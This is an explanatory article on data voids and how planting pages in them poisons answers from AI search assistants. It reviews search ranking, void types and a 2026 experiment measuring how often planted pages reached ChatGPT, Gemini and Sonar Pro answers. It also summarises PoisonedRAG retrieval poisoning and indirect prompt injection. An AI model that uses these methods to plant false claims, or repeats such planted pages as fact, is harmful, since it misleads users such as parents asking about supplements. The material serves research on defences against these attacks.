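# Filling data voids to poison what AI search retrieves, and whether search engines' defences carry over

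## How search engines and AI assistants choose the pages they use

A search engine is a program that finds web pages matching the words a person types and lists them in order. An AI assistant with web search is a chatbot that runs such searches itself and writes an answer from the results. Search engines now do much the same on their own results pages. Google's AI Overviews, introduced in 2024, put a summary from a language model above the ordinary links. The answer can only be as good as the pages that reach the model, and some search terms, called data voids, have hardly any reliable pages. Anyone who publishes pages for such a term has a fair chance of supplying what the assistant reads. Search engines have had years to develop defences against this. Whether those defences still work when a model reads the pages depends on how the two systems choose them, which is easiest to see by following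 one question through both.

An example from Google's guide for website owners will do: "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds".

### From the question to a page of links

A search engine does most of its work before anyone types a question. Google's technical guide to its search engine divides the process into three stages, the first of which is crawling, or fetching copies of pages. Because the web has no central register, automated programs called crawlers find new pages by following links from pages they already have. Site owners can also submit lists of their own pages. An algorithm determines which sites the crawler visits, how often it returns and how many pages it fetches each time. Crawlers cannot reach some pages, either because the pages require a login or because the site owner has barred crawlers.

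The second stage, indexing, organises the fetched pages so that they can be searched quickly. Google analyses the text, titles, images and video on each page, groups near-identical pages and picks one to represent each group. It stores the results in its index, a database that covers hundreds of billions of pages and other items. Google doesn't index every page it crawls, and poor quality is one of the reasons it gives for leaving a page out. Its description of this stage doesn't mention checking whether a page is true.

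When someone then asks the lawn question, the engine has to find pages that match it. Matching only the literal words would miss some good pages, since a gardening page may talk about dandelions and turf and never use the word "lawn". Google's guide to its ranking systems lists several that work on meaning. RankBrain relates words to concepts, so a page can match without containing the exact words of the query. Neural matching compares the concepts in a query with the concepts on a page. BERT, an older and smaller kind of language model than those behind chatbots, interprets words in combination. Another system scores individual passages, so one useful paragraph can help a long page that is mostly about something else.

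For a common question this still leaves far too many candidates. The engine cuts the index down to some tens of thousands of pages, scores a few hundred of them closely and shows about ten on the first page of results. Ordering the candidates is called ranking, and Google says hundreds of factors go into relevance. Some depend on the person asking, so a search for bicycle repair shops gives different results in Paris and in Hong Kong. Others depend on the page and its site. PageRank, which Google has used in some form since its launch, treats a link to a page as a kind of vote for it, and gives more weight to links from pages that have many votes themselves. Another system, Navboost, uses about thirteen months of records of which results people clicked after entering a query. The engine has plenty of all this evidence for the lawn question, because many people have written about weeds, linked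 to each other's advice and clicked on it.

The search engine finally shows the reader a page of titles, web addresses and short extracts, often with advertisements. Google generally shows no more than two results from the same site. The reader then chooses a result, partly by judging the sources. For example, a reader can tell a university gardening service from a shop selling weedkiller before opening either page.

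A high position in search results is worth money, so site owners work for it. Search engine optimisation is building and writing pages so that search engines can find them, interpret them and rank them higher. Google recommends much of this work, such as making text accessible to crawlers and reducing duplicate pages. Search spam is material or behaviour that breaks a search engine's rules to gain a ranking the page would not otherwise get. For example, Google's policies forbid mass-producing separate pages for every variant of a query when the main purpose is to manipulate rankings or AI answers.

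Consultants now sell a version of the same service for AI answers under names like "generative engine optimisation". In a guide that PPC Land's *Google's new guide for AI search* dates to May 2026, Google tells site owners to ignore most of the special tricks, arguing that its AI features rely on its ordinary ranking and spam systems. Google has an interest in discouraging manipulation, and the guide covers only Google.

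### Rare queries

The lawn question is easy mostly because it is popular. When queries are sorted by how often people enter them, a small number of very common ones come first, followed by an enormous number of rare ones known as the long tail. About 15 percent of the queries Google receives each day are new to it, John Mueller of its search relations team said in a talk, according to notes in Search Engine Journal's *Google Revisits 15% Unseen Queries Statistic In Context Of AI Search*. Mueller had thought language models might increase the share, but it has stayed about the same.

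A query can be new without being hard to answer. Someone who asks about weeds in an unusual way still wants the same gardening pages, and systems that match meaning exist largely to find those pages despite the wording. A query is harder to answer when its subject is obscure. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe et al., 2026) gives the example of a parent who asks whether a supplement called "Ulvexa" is safe for a child. The supplement is a hoax with a made-up name, and the only pages about it come from the people selling it.

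For a search about Ulvexa, the engine has little of the information it had for the lawn query. Few pages contain the name, so narrowing the results to ten excludes hardly any of them. Few outside sites link to those pages, so link-based ranking has little to count. Nobody has searched for the name before, so there are no past clicks to show which results satisfied people and which they quickly left for another. An engine with fewer users than Google has even less to work with because it receives fewer rare queries. Google's newer language systems can fill some of the gap by generalising from similar queries, and they may well recognise a question about a child's health. But they cannot rank an independent page about Ulvexa above the seller's page if no one has written one.

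### From the question to a written answer

An AI assistant adds several steps to this process, starting with deciding whether to search. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, its documentation for developers using Claude models, says that Claude searches when a request depends on information that is current, changing or outside its training data, and answers directly when the request involves established facts, basic science or creative writing. Developers can instruct Claude to search more or less readily. ChatGPT users can also request a search themselves.

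On a results page, the equivalent step is deciding whether to show a summary at all. In its remedies ruling in the Google antitrust case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) found that AI Overviews do not appear for every query. A Google executive testified that one appears when the company considers the information high-quality and the summary a useful addition to the page.

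If the assistant does search, the model writes the query. This is the first big difference from ordinary search, where the engine starts from the words the person types, even if it then corrects spelling or adds synonyms. In Google's version, which its guide calls query fan-out, the model generates several related queries and runs them at the same time. For the weedy lawn, these might include "remove weeds without chemicals" and "best herbicides for lawns", though the person typed neither. Google's documentation for developers who build on its Gemini models describes the same arrangement, in which the model determines whether a search would improve the answer, then writes and runs one or more queries.

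OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs aimed at a target called CCR8. ChatGPT might first send a search partner the query "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after looking at the results, send "CHS-114 conference 2025", a much rarer query than anything the researcher typed. Rewriting can also turn an eccentric phrasing into a common one with good pages behind it. A rare term in a user's question may therefore never reach the search engine, and the answer to an ordinary question may rest partly on a rare query the user never saw. ChatGPT can also use the user's location and saved memories when it rewrites, so two people who ask the same question may set off different searches. In OpenAI's example, a user whom ChatGPT remembers as a vegan in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants, and ChatGPT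 searches for good vegan restaurants in San Francisco.

The queries go to a search index, which varies by product. Google's AI features use Google's own index. For business and education accounts, OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* says that ChatGPT may send queries to Microsoft's Bing. OpenAI also runs its own crawler. It explains how it orders results in only one sentence, which says that it weighs multiple factors meant to help users find relevant and reliable information. Outsiders have to test the product to learn more.

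The second difference is how much the model reads. A person shown ten links usually opens a few at most, but in the basic version of Anthropic's search tool, every result goes into the model's context window, the text it has before it when it writes. A question about a single fact typically takes one to three searches, and research that compares several things can take ten or more. The model doesn't necessarily weigh everything it receives. Anthropic points out that much of the material can be irrelevant, and in newer versions of the tool, Claude writes and runs a small program that filters the results so that only the relevant parts reach the context window. Anthropic describes this as filtering for relevance, which doesn't ensure reliability. A seller's page about Ulvexa is highly relevant to a question about Ulvexa, whether or not its claims are reliable.

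Finally, the model writes its answer from the passages it has and adds citations. Engineers call the whole process of fetching material and writing from it retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding. The retrieval corpus is the collection of pages or documents the system can search. Gemini's citations mark the start and end of a stretch of the answer and link it to a web address. Claude's include up to 150 characters of the cited text. OpenAI warns that citations can be incomplete, outdated or wrong, and advises users to open the source.

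Guerra and colleagues classify each page that a search returns by whether the answer contains its content and a link to it. A page is "cited" if both appear, "used" if only the content does, "listed" if only the link does, and "absent" if neither does. Measuring influence by links alone would miss pages that an answer paraphrases without linking to them and would count pages that contributed nothing.

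The third difference is what the person sees. On a results page for an obscure term, the reader can notice that the links are an odd mixture of blogs and fringe forums, with no reputable source among them. Guerra and colleagues argue that a written answer hides these warning signs because it reads just as fluently when it is based on one bad page as when it is based on forty good ones. Their argument is persuasive, but it rests on the design of the interfaces, since their experiments measure what assistants write and not what readers notice. Citations restore some of the lost information by showing where a statement came from, but a reader who sees a single link cannot tell whether the assistant left out better pages or retrieved no others.

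AI Overviews fall somewhere in between, because the ordinary links still appear below them. The District Court cited some evidence that such features reduce interaction with ordinary results. It also cited a statement in a Google document that links inside an Overview attract more clicks than the same pages would as plain links. In *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*, Budaraju (2026) announced changes to how links appear in AI Overviews and in AI Mode, Google's more conversational form of search.

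### Retrieval and training

Web pages also reach language models through training, which is a much slower route. Before a model is used, its developers train it on huge quantities of text, most of it from public web pages. According to the District Court's summary, exposure to the text adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until its predictions reflect the information in the data. A trained model can then output 1809 as the year Abraham Lincoln was born without looking it up, but it holds no copy of a particular page that it could consult or reliably cite. Developers then train the model further to give it the abilities and manner they want.

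Retrieval does not change the model's parameters. The page enters the context window for one conversation, and the next person to ask the question sets off a new search. A page published this morning can therefore appear in a model's answer this afternoon if the search index has picked it up, even if the model's training ended in the spring. Once a page drops out of the index, new searches stop returning it, whereas something a model learned in training stays there until the developers train it further or replace it.

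Obscure terms tend to lead an assistant to take the faster route. Guerra and colleagues note that such a term is unlikely to have been in the training data, and needing material from outside that data is one of Claude's triggers for searching. The model then has little stored information on the subject to check the search results against. In the lawn example, it could detect that a page recommending table salt as a weedkiller contradicts most of the gardening advice in its training data. With Ulvexa, it may have a fair amount of information about supplements and children in general, but its only information about the product may come from the retrieved pages.

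## What a data void is, and how filling one differs from other poisoning

"Ulvexa" is an unusually clean data void, since nobody used the name before its seller did. Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, coined the term "data void". In *Making Sense of Data Voids* (2024), published by the research institute Data & Society, his co-author and the institute's founder, danah boyd, recalls that in 2016 people on web forums were swapping ways to beat Google by capturing terms that few others used, and that conspiracy theorists and supplement salesmen were refining the technique. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) applied the name to search terms for which the relevant data is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". A slightly narrower definition is more useful for judging defences: a data void is a search term or phrasing for which reliable, relevant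 pages are missing or very few.

A data void is specific to the search terms a person or program uses, so good material on the same subject may exist under another name. A term with thousands of results is still a void if hardly any of them are reliable.

Some researchers also include demand in their definition of a data void. *Datavoidant* (2022), which describes a tool for dealing with political voids on social media, counts a term as a void when many people want information about it and credible information is scarce or absent. That would exclude terms that hardly anyone has searched for yet, but Golebiewski and boyd thought most searches that end in a void were rare. It makes more sense to treat demand separately, as something that affects how much harm a void can do.

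### Five types

In the enlarged 2019 edition of *Data Voids*, Golebiewski and boyd sort voids into five types according to how they arise.

A breaking-news void opens when an event sends people to a search term that had almost no pages the day before, as happened with Sutherland Springs, Texas, after a mass shooting in 2017. These voids close by themselves once news organisations cover the event, which can happen quickly. In February 2020 a faulty app delayed the results of the Iowa Democratic caucuses, and rumours of vote-rigging sent people searching. *Filling the Data Void* (EC, Copeland and colleagues, 2020) compared the timing of searches with the timing of news stories. Several outlets, including MSNBC and the Seattle Times, were addressing the rumour during the surge in searches and slightly before it. Most people who searched then would probably have found reliable coverage, although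 the researchers had no record of the results Google showed.

Strategic new terms are phrases that manipulators introduce, and create web pages about, before outsiders hear them. The usual example is "crisis actor", though the phrase is not strictly new. EC and colleagues trace it to emergency training, in which crisis actors play victims so that first responders can practise. After the Sandy Hook school shooting in 2012, conspiracy theorists began using it for real survivors and bereaved parents, accusing them of faking. Interest stayed low for years, apart from brief rises after other attacks. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, conspiracy theorists called a surviving student, David Hogg, a crisis actor. CNN interviewed him about the accusation, and searches soared. In a passage reproduced in Nieman Lab's *Watch your language* (2019), Golebiewski and boyd write that people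 found conspiratorial material that had been building up for years, and that it came first in nearly every kind of search until debunking videos began to overtake it.

Terms can also become voids as they age, because writers stop using them before readers stop searching for them. Anyone who still publishes under an old term then gets its audience. Guerra and colleagues used such a term in their experiments, "heart balm actions", an old name for lawsuits over emotional harm. A less clear-cut example is "social justice", which boyd (2019) discussed in *Agnotology and Epistemological Fragmentation*. A student who heard the phrase in class and looked it up on YouTube would first find a video from the conservative organisation PragerU, suggesting that social justice was not real. There is plenty of scholarship on social justice, but boyd complained that too little of it was on YouTube, where students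 were searching. A void therefore depends on the collection as well as the term, and two AI assistants that use different search indexes will have somewhat different voids.

A fragmented concept is a single subject that different groups discuss in different words. During a Catholic Church abuse scandal in the summer of 2018, searches for "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" at first brought up separate sets of pages with different ideological slants. Search systems that match meaning should close some of these gaps, as should assistants that rewrite a question before searching. Guerra and colleagues expected this when they invented their own alternative terms, such as "dual-proof login" for two-factor authentication. They kept a term only if a search for it still brought up some material on the ordinary concept.

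The last type is the problematic query, whose wording already contains a suspicion or a slur. "Did the Holocaust happen?" is the standard example. Historians have written an enormous amount about the Holocaust, but they had little reason to publish pages under that question, while deniers had a strong reason to.

The types overlap. Golebiewski and boyd's 2018 report lists "black on white crime" among problematic search terms, while EC and colleagues and Guerra and colleagues both treat it as a strategic new term. The 2018 report also had a category for results that merely reflect society's prejudices, such as image searches for "CEO" that return dozens of pictures of white men. Under the narrower definition, that isn't a data void, because there are plenty of relevant pictures and the fault lies in the selection.

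### Three near misses

Golebiewski and boyd contrast data voids with a random string of letters typed into a search box, which returns nothing because no page contains it. The string also lacks reliable pages, but nobody uses it to look for anything, so there is nobody to mislead. A random string can quickly become a void, as "Ulvexa" did when someone published a page about it and gave parents a reason to look it up.

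Manipulating answers on a well-covered subject is a different problem from filling a data void. Vaccine safety has many good pages, yet false claims about it still circulate. boyd described how anti-vaccine activists watched, linked and commented on public-health videos together with their own so that YouTube would recommend one after the other. EC and colleagues similarly consider the "crisis actor" void closed once major outlets had debunked the accusation against Hogg, even though the coverage may have introduced many more people to the conspiracy theory. On a well-covered subject, an assistant has good pages to choose from but may still choose badly. Nobody has properly measured how much harder it is for a manipulator to succeed on such subjects. Guerra and colleagues say a fair comparison would need a separate experiment, because success varies a lot from topic to topic even among voids.

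Models can also produce false statements about an obscure term without searching, which engineers call hallucination. Defences that act on pages cannot prevent this because no planted page is involved, and a reader may be unable to tell from the answer alone whether a false claim was hallucinated or came from a planted page. Guerra and colleagues distinguished the two by putting invented details into their test pages as tracers. One page, about small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow, mentioned a fictional "Prof. Benji Nato", so any answer that named him had drawn on the page.

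Before planting anything, they also checked that a void existed by asking ChatGPT for everything relevant to a proposed topic. If it searched the web and returned little or nothing, the topic was a candidate. They started with 90 ideas and kept 56, dropping some for ethical reasons and others because there was no void. "Hysteria", for example, looked like an outdated medical term but had too much authoritative material to qualify.

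### Harder cases

Golebiewski and boyd chose Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people, as an example of a data void that nobody had exploited. Bing and Google each reported tens of thousands of results, but the first page consisted mostly of entries that services like AccuWeather and City-Data generate automatically for every town in the country, along with a few Wikipedia entries, news stories and court records. Golebiewski and boyd could find only a very small number of Bing queries for the name in February 2018, and those were probably their own. They thought that someone with a new website could reach the first page of results fairly easily. The number of results is therefore a poor guide to whether a term is a void. A term can also be a void for one question and not for another. AccuWeather's page answers a question about tomorrow's weather in Harrold-Oklaunion, but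 the name may well be a void for someone asking whether the drinking water is safe.

Golebiewski and boyd call the phrase "black on white crime" a classic data void, even though plenty of pages used it, because nobody outside white supremacist circles made websites using the phrase. Official statistics on offenders and victims existed, but under other words. On June 17, 2015, the white supremacist Dylann Roof murdered nine Black worshippers at a church in Charleston, South Carolina. Roof wrote in a manifesto that he had read the Wikipedia article about Trayvon Martin, a Black teenager whom George Zimmerman had shot dead in Florida, and then typed the phrase into Google. The first site he came to belonged to the Council of Conservative Citizens, a white nationalist organisation, and had page after page about killings of white people by Black people. After the murders in Charleston, journalists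 wrote about the phrase and the results became more varied. White nationalists then moved on to "white victims of crimes by blacks".

Roof's case is good evidence that a data void can be full of pages, but weaker evidence of how search results affect people. The account is his own, and he says he had already decided from the Wikipedia article that Zimmerman was in the right. EC and colleagues suspect that whatever first leads someone to such a query matters more than the results, even if the searching finally convinces them.

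A term can be a data void even if every existing page about it is true, because the label describes how exposed the term is. Suppose an engineer names a new type of valve and describes it accurately on a single page. The term meets the definition because it has so few reliable pages, and a rival could publish a misleading second page tomorrow. Yet an assistant that repeats the engineer's description gives an accurate answer. This makes defences hard to design, since a rule against answering from a single source would block the engineer as well as the seller of Ulvexa. Guerra and colleagues accept that telling crafted disinformation from a niche or emerging view may ultimately require human oversight.

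Language creates voids on a larger scale. A subject with thousands of good English pages may have none in Igbo, which millions of people in Nigeria speak. Golebiewski and boyd studied searches in English and expected the problem to be worse in other languages because there is less material. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), a study of how language models spread false claims in different languages, offers some support for this. Its fact-checking system turned a claim into a search query and retrieved five documents from the web. Retrieval did not consistently help in languages with a weak web presence, and accuracy in Igbo stayed low whichever retrieval mode the researchers used. Thin search results may not be the only reason, since language models tend to be worse at languages with little text to train on. An assistant can also search in English and translate what it finds, which a person who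 reads only Igbo cannot do.

### Filling a void on purpose

Someone who wants to exploit a void has to choose a term, publish pages for it and get people to search for it. The last step is called priming. boyd's 2019 talk explains why the pages come first. In the 1990s the Republican strategist Frank Luntz had congressional staff push a phrase of the week, such as "death tax", through the news media. Manipulators now build up the pages before pushing the term into the news, so that anyone who looks it up finds them.

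Priming can take little effort. Golebiewski and boyd imagined drawing attention to the town of Harrold-Oklaunion by mentioning it on talk radio or editing a Wikipedia entry so that someone appeared to come from there. Guerra and colleagues picture the seller of Ulvexa joining a parents' forum, claiming that nothing else had helped their child and urging other parents to look it up. Priming can also be part of an atrocity. The man who murdered worshippers in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 used a well-known white nationalist slogan as the title of his manifesto. boyd argues that he knew reporters would repeat the title, and that people who searched for it would find white nationalist propaganda.

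People who respond to priming think they are doing their own research, which makes what they find more convincing. It is much less clear how often priming works. Guerra and colleagues assume it has already succeeded and start measuring when the user types a question, so we can't tell from their experiments how many people a manipulator could persuade to ask it.

Not every case includes all the steps. In breaking news, the event itself leads people to search for the term, so the manipulator only has to publish quickly. Mass publishing without targeting a particular term might fill voids by accident, which is one interpretation of what the pro-Kremlin Pravda network of websites does. People who correct falsehoods fill voids too. For example, Golebiewski and boyd held events where comedians, civil society groups and others helped create new material for particular terms.

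A harmless version of the whole process took place in 2004. An affiliate marketing network called DarkBlue and a forum called Search Guild challenged website owners to reach the top of Google's results for "nigritude ultramarine", a nonsense phrase that plays on DarkBlue's name. A search for the phrase returned nothing on May 7, the day the contest was announced, according to Search Engine Journal (2004). New pages then appeared in the results daily. The prizes were an iPod mini and a Sony monitor, for the pages in first place on June 7 and July 7. After the first round, Techdirt's *Clawing Your Way To The Top Of Google* (2004) pointed to spammers' old method of collecting many links.

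The winner was Anil Dash, a blogger who considered much of the search optimisation trade barely better than spammers. In *Optimizing Search Engine Optimization*, Dash (2004) says he entered on June 4, four weeks after the start. He published one blog post and asked readers to link to it. Nieman Lab attributes his win to those links and to his blog's existing standing with Google. Some of the professionals thought this was unfair. The post was still Google's first result for the phrase in 2019.

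Nobody came away with a false belief, because the phrase meant nothing, but the contest shows that voids are not always easy to fill. Getting a page into the results for an empty phrase was easy. Once hundreds of others were competing for it, staying on top took links and reputation, as it does for an ordinary query. A manipulator's advantage comes from being the only one targeting a term, so manipulators have good reason to choose terms that nobody else is watching.

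### Other ways to poison an answer

Planting pages in a data void is one kind of retrieval poisoning, which means placing false or slanted material where a system will fetch it. Much of the research on retrieval poisoning has studied questions that the corpus already answers well. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) assumed an attacker who can add a few texts to the corpus and wants a chosen wrong answer to a chosen question, such as "Tim Cook" when someone asks who the CEO of OpenAI is.

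They derived two conditions that each planted text has to meet. To meet the retrieval condition, the text must be among the handful the system fetches for the question. Their system converted the question and every text into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and fetched the five texts whose vectors were most similar to the question's. To meet the generation condition, the text must lead the model to give the attacker's answer when the model reads nothing else. They reasoned that the model would then also be more likely to give that answer when it reads the text alongside others.

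The main experiment used 100 factual questions and a corpus of about 2.7 million texts from Wikipedia. Before the attack, the system answered 70 percent of the questions correctly. After the researchers added five texts per question, it gave the attacker's answer 97 percent of the time with Google's PaLM 2 as the model. That model is long obsolete, so the percentage is mainly of historical interest. The comparisons with simpler attacks remain more useful because they show what happens when a text fails one of the conditions. Strings of random characters that matched the questions mathematically reached the model almost every time, but led to the attacker's answer in only 1 percent of cases because they contained no answer. Plain false passages that were not designed to be retrieved succeeded 69 percent of the time. In another corpus, where the system fetched nearly all such passages, they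 succeeded every time.

The attackers also planted five texts for five retrieval places, which left little room for anything else. Almost everything the model read about the question was false, even though the corpus still contained the genuine passages. The attackers had in effect created a void inside the context window for a subject that Wikipedia covers well. Much of that work is unnecessary in a real void, because few other pages compete with a plain false page for retrieval, and little else in the results contradicts it.

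The parallel has limits. The system in *PoisonedRAG* ranked texts only by similarity, without considering links, site reputation or spam rules. The attacker also needed a way to add texts to the corpus. Zou and colleagues suggest malicious edits to Wikipedia, an insider at a company or, for a corpus collected from the internet, the attacker's own website. Guerra and colleagues class the attack as requiring access to an internal corpus, which seems a little too strict, since an attacker can also add to a corpus by publishing on the open web. The more important difference is that Zou and colleagues' attacker has to outrank good texts. A follow-up, *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), cut the number of planted texts to one per question and still manipulated the answers.

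An attacker can also hide instructions in a page, hoping that a model reading it will obey them as if they came from the user. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The page doesn't have to make a convincing case about the facts. In Zou and colleagues' main experiment, texts containing such instructions produced the attacker's answer 62 percent of the time, less often than plain false passages did. They also note that earlier studies had detected injected instructions with high accuracy, since articles don't usually contain instructions to a model.

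Training-data poisoning targets the model itself. The attacker has to get material into the data before the developers train on it, then wait for the new model. Zou and colleagues point out that this is difficult when the model comes from a large company. If it works, though, removing the original page won't undo it.

Link spam on a popular query needs no access to the model or its data, but the spammer has to compete with established sites. To plant false advice about weedy lawns, for example, a spammer would have to outrank gardening sites that have collected links and clicks for years. Building enough artificial links to do that leaves a pattern that search engines can look for.

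| Route | What the attacker must control | What a defender could look for |
|---|---|---|
| Filling a data void | A page in the search index, and some influence over the words people search with | Very little in the page itself |
| Adding texts to a corpus that covers the question | A way to add or edit documents | Several texts pressing the same odd answer, unless one is enough |
| Hiding instructions in a page | A page the model will read | An order addressed to the model |
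| Poisoning training data | Text that developers collect before training | Suspicious material in the training data |
| Link spam on a popular query | Enough links or sites to overtake established pages | Unnatural links and repeated keywords |

The page about the Singapore Airshow shows how little evidence of an attack a filled void can give a defender. It was an ordinary-looking article with an author and a date. It explained that small aircraft are red because red stands out best in humid haze, and credited the finding to the fictional professor. It contained no hidden instructions for a filter to find, and it needed no artificial links. Zou and colleagues tried a statistical check that flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, but it was not enough to stop even their purpose-built texts. A fluent article like this one would be even harder for such a check to detect.

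The remaining clue is that the claim is false, which a defender can discover only by comparing it with something else. Thousands of independent pages are available for checking a claim about two-factor authentication, but only one is available for the professor's study, and the professor appears on that page.

Motive is just as hard to tell from the page. EC and colleagues left people's reasons for creating misleading material out of their framework for judging the harm of voids, because intent is so hard to establish online. Some of the people who publish under a fringe term believe what they write. Honest businesses also do much the same things as the seller of Ulvexa. A company with a genuine new supplement would choose a name nobody had used, put up a page about it and encourage parents to look it up.

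## How often a single planted page reaches the answer

Guerra and colleagues asked each of three AI assistants, in three different tones, why so many small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were red. Six of the nine answers cited the planted page with the fictional professor, and two more listed it among their sources. Another planted page, about "dual-proof login", appeared in none of the nine answers to its question. Across all 56 voids they tested, the planted page reached 31 percent of the answers.

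Most experiments with planted pages use simulated search results. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) gives the usual reason: publishing misleading material would contaminate the public web and might affect real users. Guerra and colleagues published real pages and waited for search engines to find them, so their figures account for the chance that a page is never found.

### Fifty-six pages and 504 answers

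The researchers chose claims that would do little harm if a stranger came across them. One claim was that green jackets at an AI summit in New Delhi were coordinated political branding, and another was that phones were going back to sharing files by infrared. For each void, ChatGPT-5.2 drafted one page of 700 to 1,000 words in the style of a professional publication, and two of the researchers checked it. The voids covered business, health, law, politics and technology, with ten to twelve for each of the five types of void.

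The researchers also asked ChatGPT about 23 of the voids before any planted page went up. It denied the claim or term in 17 cases and related the term to something real in the other six. Three of those six answers contained unsupported claims.

The pages differed mainly in how easily search engines could find them, which Guerra and colleagues call visibility. They put 20 high-visibility pages on a site that was more than six years old, had links from elsewhere and already had other pages in search indexes. They put 21 medium-visibility pages on brand-new sites and told Google about them. The remaining 15 also went on brand-new sites, but the researchers told nobody about them, so a crawler would have had to come across them. Google indexed the high- and medium-visibility pages within 48 hours.

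Guerra and colleagues then posed as users whom a manipulator had already persuaded to look something up. Their questions were short and contained the planted term or claim. In an excited version, the user might add that the idea sounded intriguing, and in a sceptical one, that they had some doubts. The researchers put these questions to ChatGPT-5.2 through its website, and to Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro through their developer interfaces, after checking that these matched the public versions.

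The researchers asked about each void in three tones on three assistants, which gave nine answers per void and 504 in all. They repeated the questions daily because answers varied from day to day. They analysed the answers from the 25th day after publication, when more than 80 percent of the voids had the same outcome as in the previous run on every assistant. Over the last five days, though, the outcome changed at least once for 23 to 34 percent of the voids, depending on the assistant, so two people who ask the same thing in the same week may well get different sources.

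Guerra and colleagues then sorted the answers by whether the planted page was cited (content and link), used (content only), listed (link only) or absent. They counted the first three as successes for the attacker. In practice, an answer counted as cited if it had an inline link to the page.

### The site mattered more than the wording

Of the 504 answers, 144 cited the planted page, five used it without a link and seven only listed it. Counting all three as successes gives 156, or 31.0 percent. None of the successes involved the 15 low-visibility pages, and excluding those pages raises the rate to 42.3 percent.

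| Assistant | High visibility (20 pages) | Medium visibility (21 pages) | Low visibility (15 pages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47 of 60 | 9 of 63 | 0 of 45 |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 23 of 60 | 27 of 63 | 0 of 45 |
| Sonar Pro | 31 of 60 | 19 of 63 | 0 of 45 |
| All three | 101 of 180 (56%) | 55 of 189 (29%) | 0 of 135 |

Guerra and colleagues detected no overall difference between the assistants: the attack succeeded in 56 of 168 answers for Gemini and 50 of 168 for each of the others. But with Gemini, it succeeded 78 percent of the time when the page was on the established site and 14 percent when it was on the new ones, while with ChatGPT it succeeded slightly more often on the new ones. Their regression, which estimates the effect of each factor with the others held fixed, had no term for combinations of assistant and site, so it couldn't detect this difference. If the pattern is real,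 an established site helps an attacker a great deal with Gemini and hardly at all with ChatGPT. However, all 20 high-visibility pages were on the same site, so something peculiar to that site might explain the gap.

Success also varied by type of void. Added up page by page, the results give a success rate of 49 percent for breaking-news voids (44 of 90 answers), 33 percent for strategic new terms, 29 percent for outdated terms, 27 percent for fragmented concepts and 19 percent for problematic queries (19 of 99 answers). Guerra and colleagues suggest that news pages benefit from being recent and tied to a real event, and that loaded questions may trigger a model's safeguards, but they didn't test either explanation.

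The question's tone had a small effect at most. Excited questions led to the planted page 57 times out of 168, neutral ones 52 times and sceptical ones 47 times. The order is as expected, but differences this small could easily be chance.

The researchers also tested five features of writing and layout that consultants and earlier studies associate with being cited by AI assistants. In a preliminary test on difficult questions for which good pages existed, all five were associated with higher rates of retrieval, citation or both. In the data voids, the 46 pages with the features did no better than the ten without them. A plausible reason is that these features help a page outrank competing pages, and there are very few of those in a void.

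A small experiment can miss a real effect, so Guerra and colleagues also tested how large an effect they could rule out. They concluded that no assistant, tone or set of page features changed the odds of success by a factor of two or more. But they measured each effect relative to an average, so the odds for two assistants could still differ almost fourfold, with one almost twofold above the average and the other almost twofold below it. For the page features, they could rule out a 1.5-fold departure from the average, which still allows a difference of up to 2.25-fold between pages with and without them.

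### Odds ratios and the fifteen pages

The same kind of average makes the study's headline visibility figures easy to misread. Odds are the number of successes for each failure. High-visibility pages, which were on the established site, had 101 successes and 79 failures, so their odds were about 1.3. Medium-visibility pages, which were on the new sites, had 55 successes and 134 failures, so their odds were about 0.4. In the raw counts, the odds were roughly three times as high on the established site as on the new sites.

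The regression gives odds ratios of 17.5 for high visibility, 3.4 for medium and 0.02 for low. Each ratio compares one level of visibility with the average of all three, calculated from the logarithms of the odds with each level weighted equally. The low-visibility pages had no successes, which pulls that average far down and inflates the other two ratios. The 17.5 therefore doesn't mean that an established site makes success 17.5 times as likely, or that it multiplies the odds by 17.5 compared with a new site. Dividing 17.5 by 3.4 compares high visibility with medium and gives an odds ratio of about five. This is more than the threefold difference in the raw counts because the regression adjusts for the other factors and for some voids being easier to exploit than others.

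The 0.02 is the least informative of the three numbers. When a group has no successes, any odds close to zero fit the data about equally well, so the exact figure depends largely on the statistical method.

The 135 failed answers about low-visibility pages came from only 15 pages, each of which the researchers asked about nine times. If the answers were independent, they would rule out a true success rate much above 2 percent. But if a search engine hasn't found a page, asking in a different tone or on a different assistant will often fail for the same reason. For estimating how many such pages would eventually get found, there are therefore only 15 observations. Even if 18 percent of pages like these reached an answer within 25 days, there would be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in a sample of 15. Guerra and colleagues' result is good evidence that most neglected pages on new sites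 fail to reach an answer in the first month, but weaker evidence that practically all of them fail.

Differences between individual voids account for nearly 37 percent of the variation left after the regression allows for type, visibility and the other factors. On the same established site, the page about green jackets reached all nine answers, while the page about infrared file sharing and another claiming that governments use 5G towers to push people into rural areas reached none. Nobody knows why. Of the 41 pages with high or medium visibility, 33 reached at least one answer, so a manipulator who targeted a handful of terms would probably get a page into an answer for at least one of them.

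### What an attacker gets from a success

A manipulator gains more from an answer that repeats a planted claim as fact than from one that mentions the page but says that no other source supports it. Guerra and colleagues found a hedge or warning in 40 (27 percent) of the 149 answers that cited or used a planted page. The other 109, about 22 percent of all 504 answers, had none. The 22 percent figure is probably a better estimate of the serious failures than 31 percent, but it is still imperfect because an answer that linked to a planted page counted even if it didn't repeat the false claim.

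Asking sceptically did more to prompt a warning than to keep the planted page out. Warnings appeared in 18 of 44 answers to sceptical questions, 14 of 55 to excited ones and 8 of 50 to neutral ones. ChatGPT and Sonar Pro each included a warning in about a third of cases, and Gemini in 18 percent. These figures don't measure whether readers notice the warnings.

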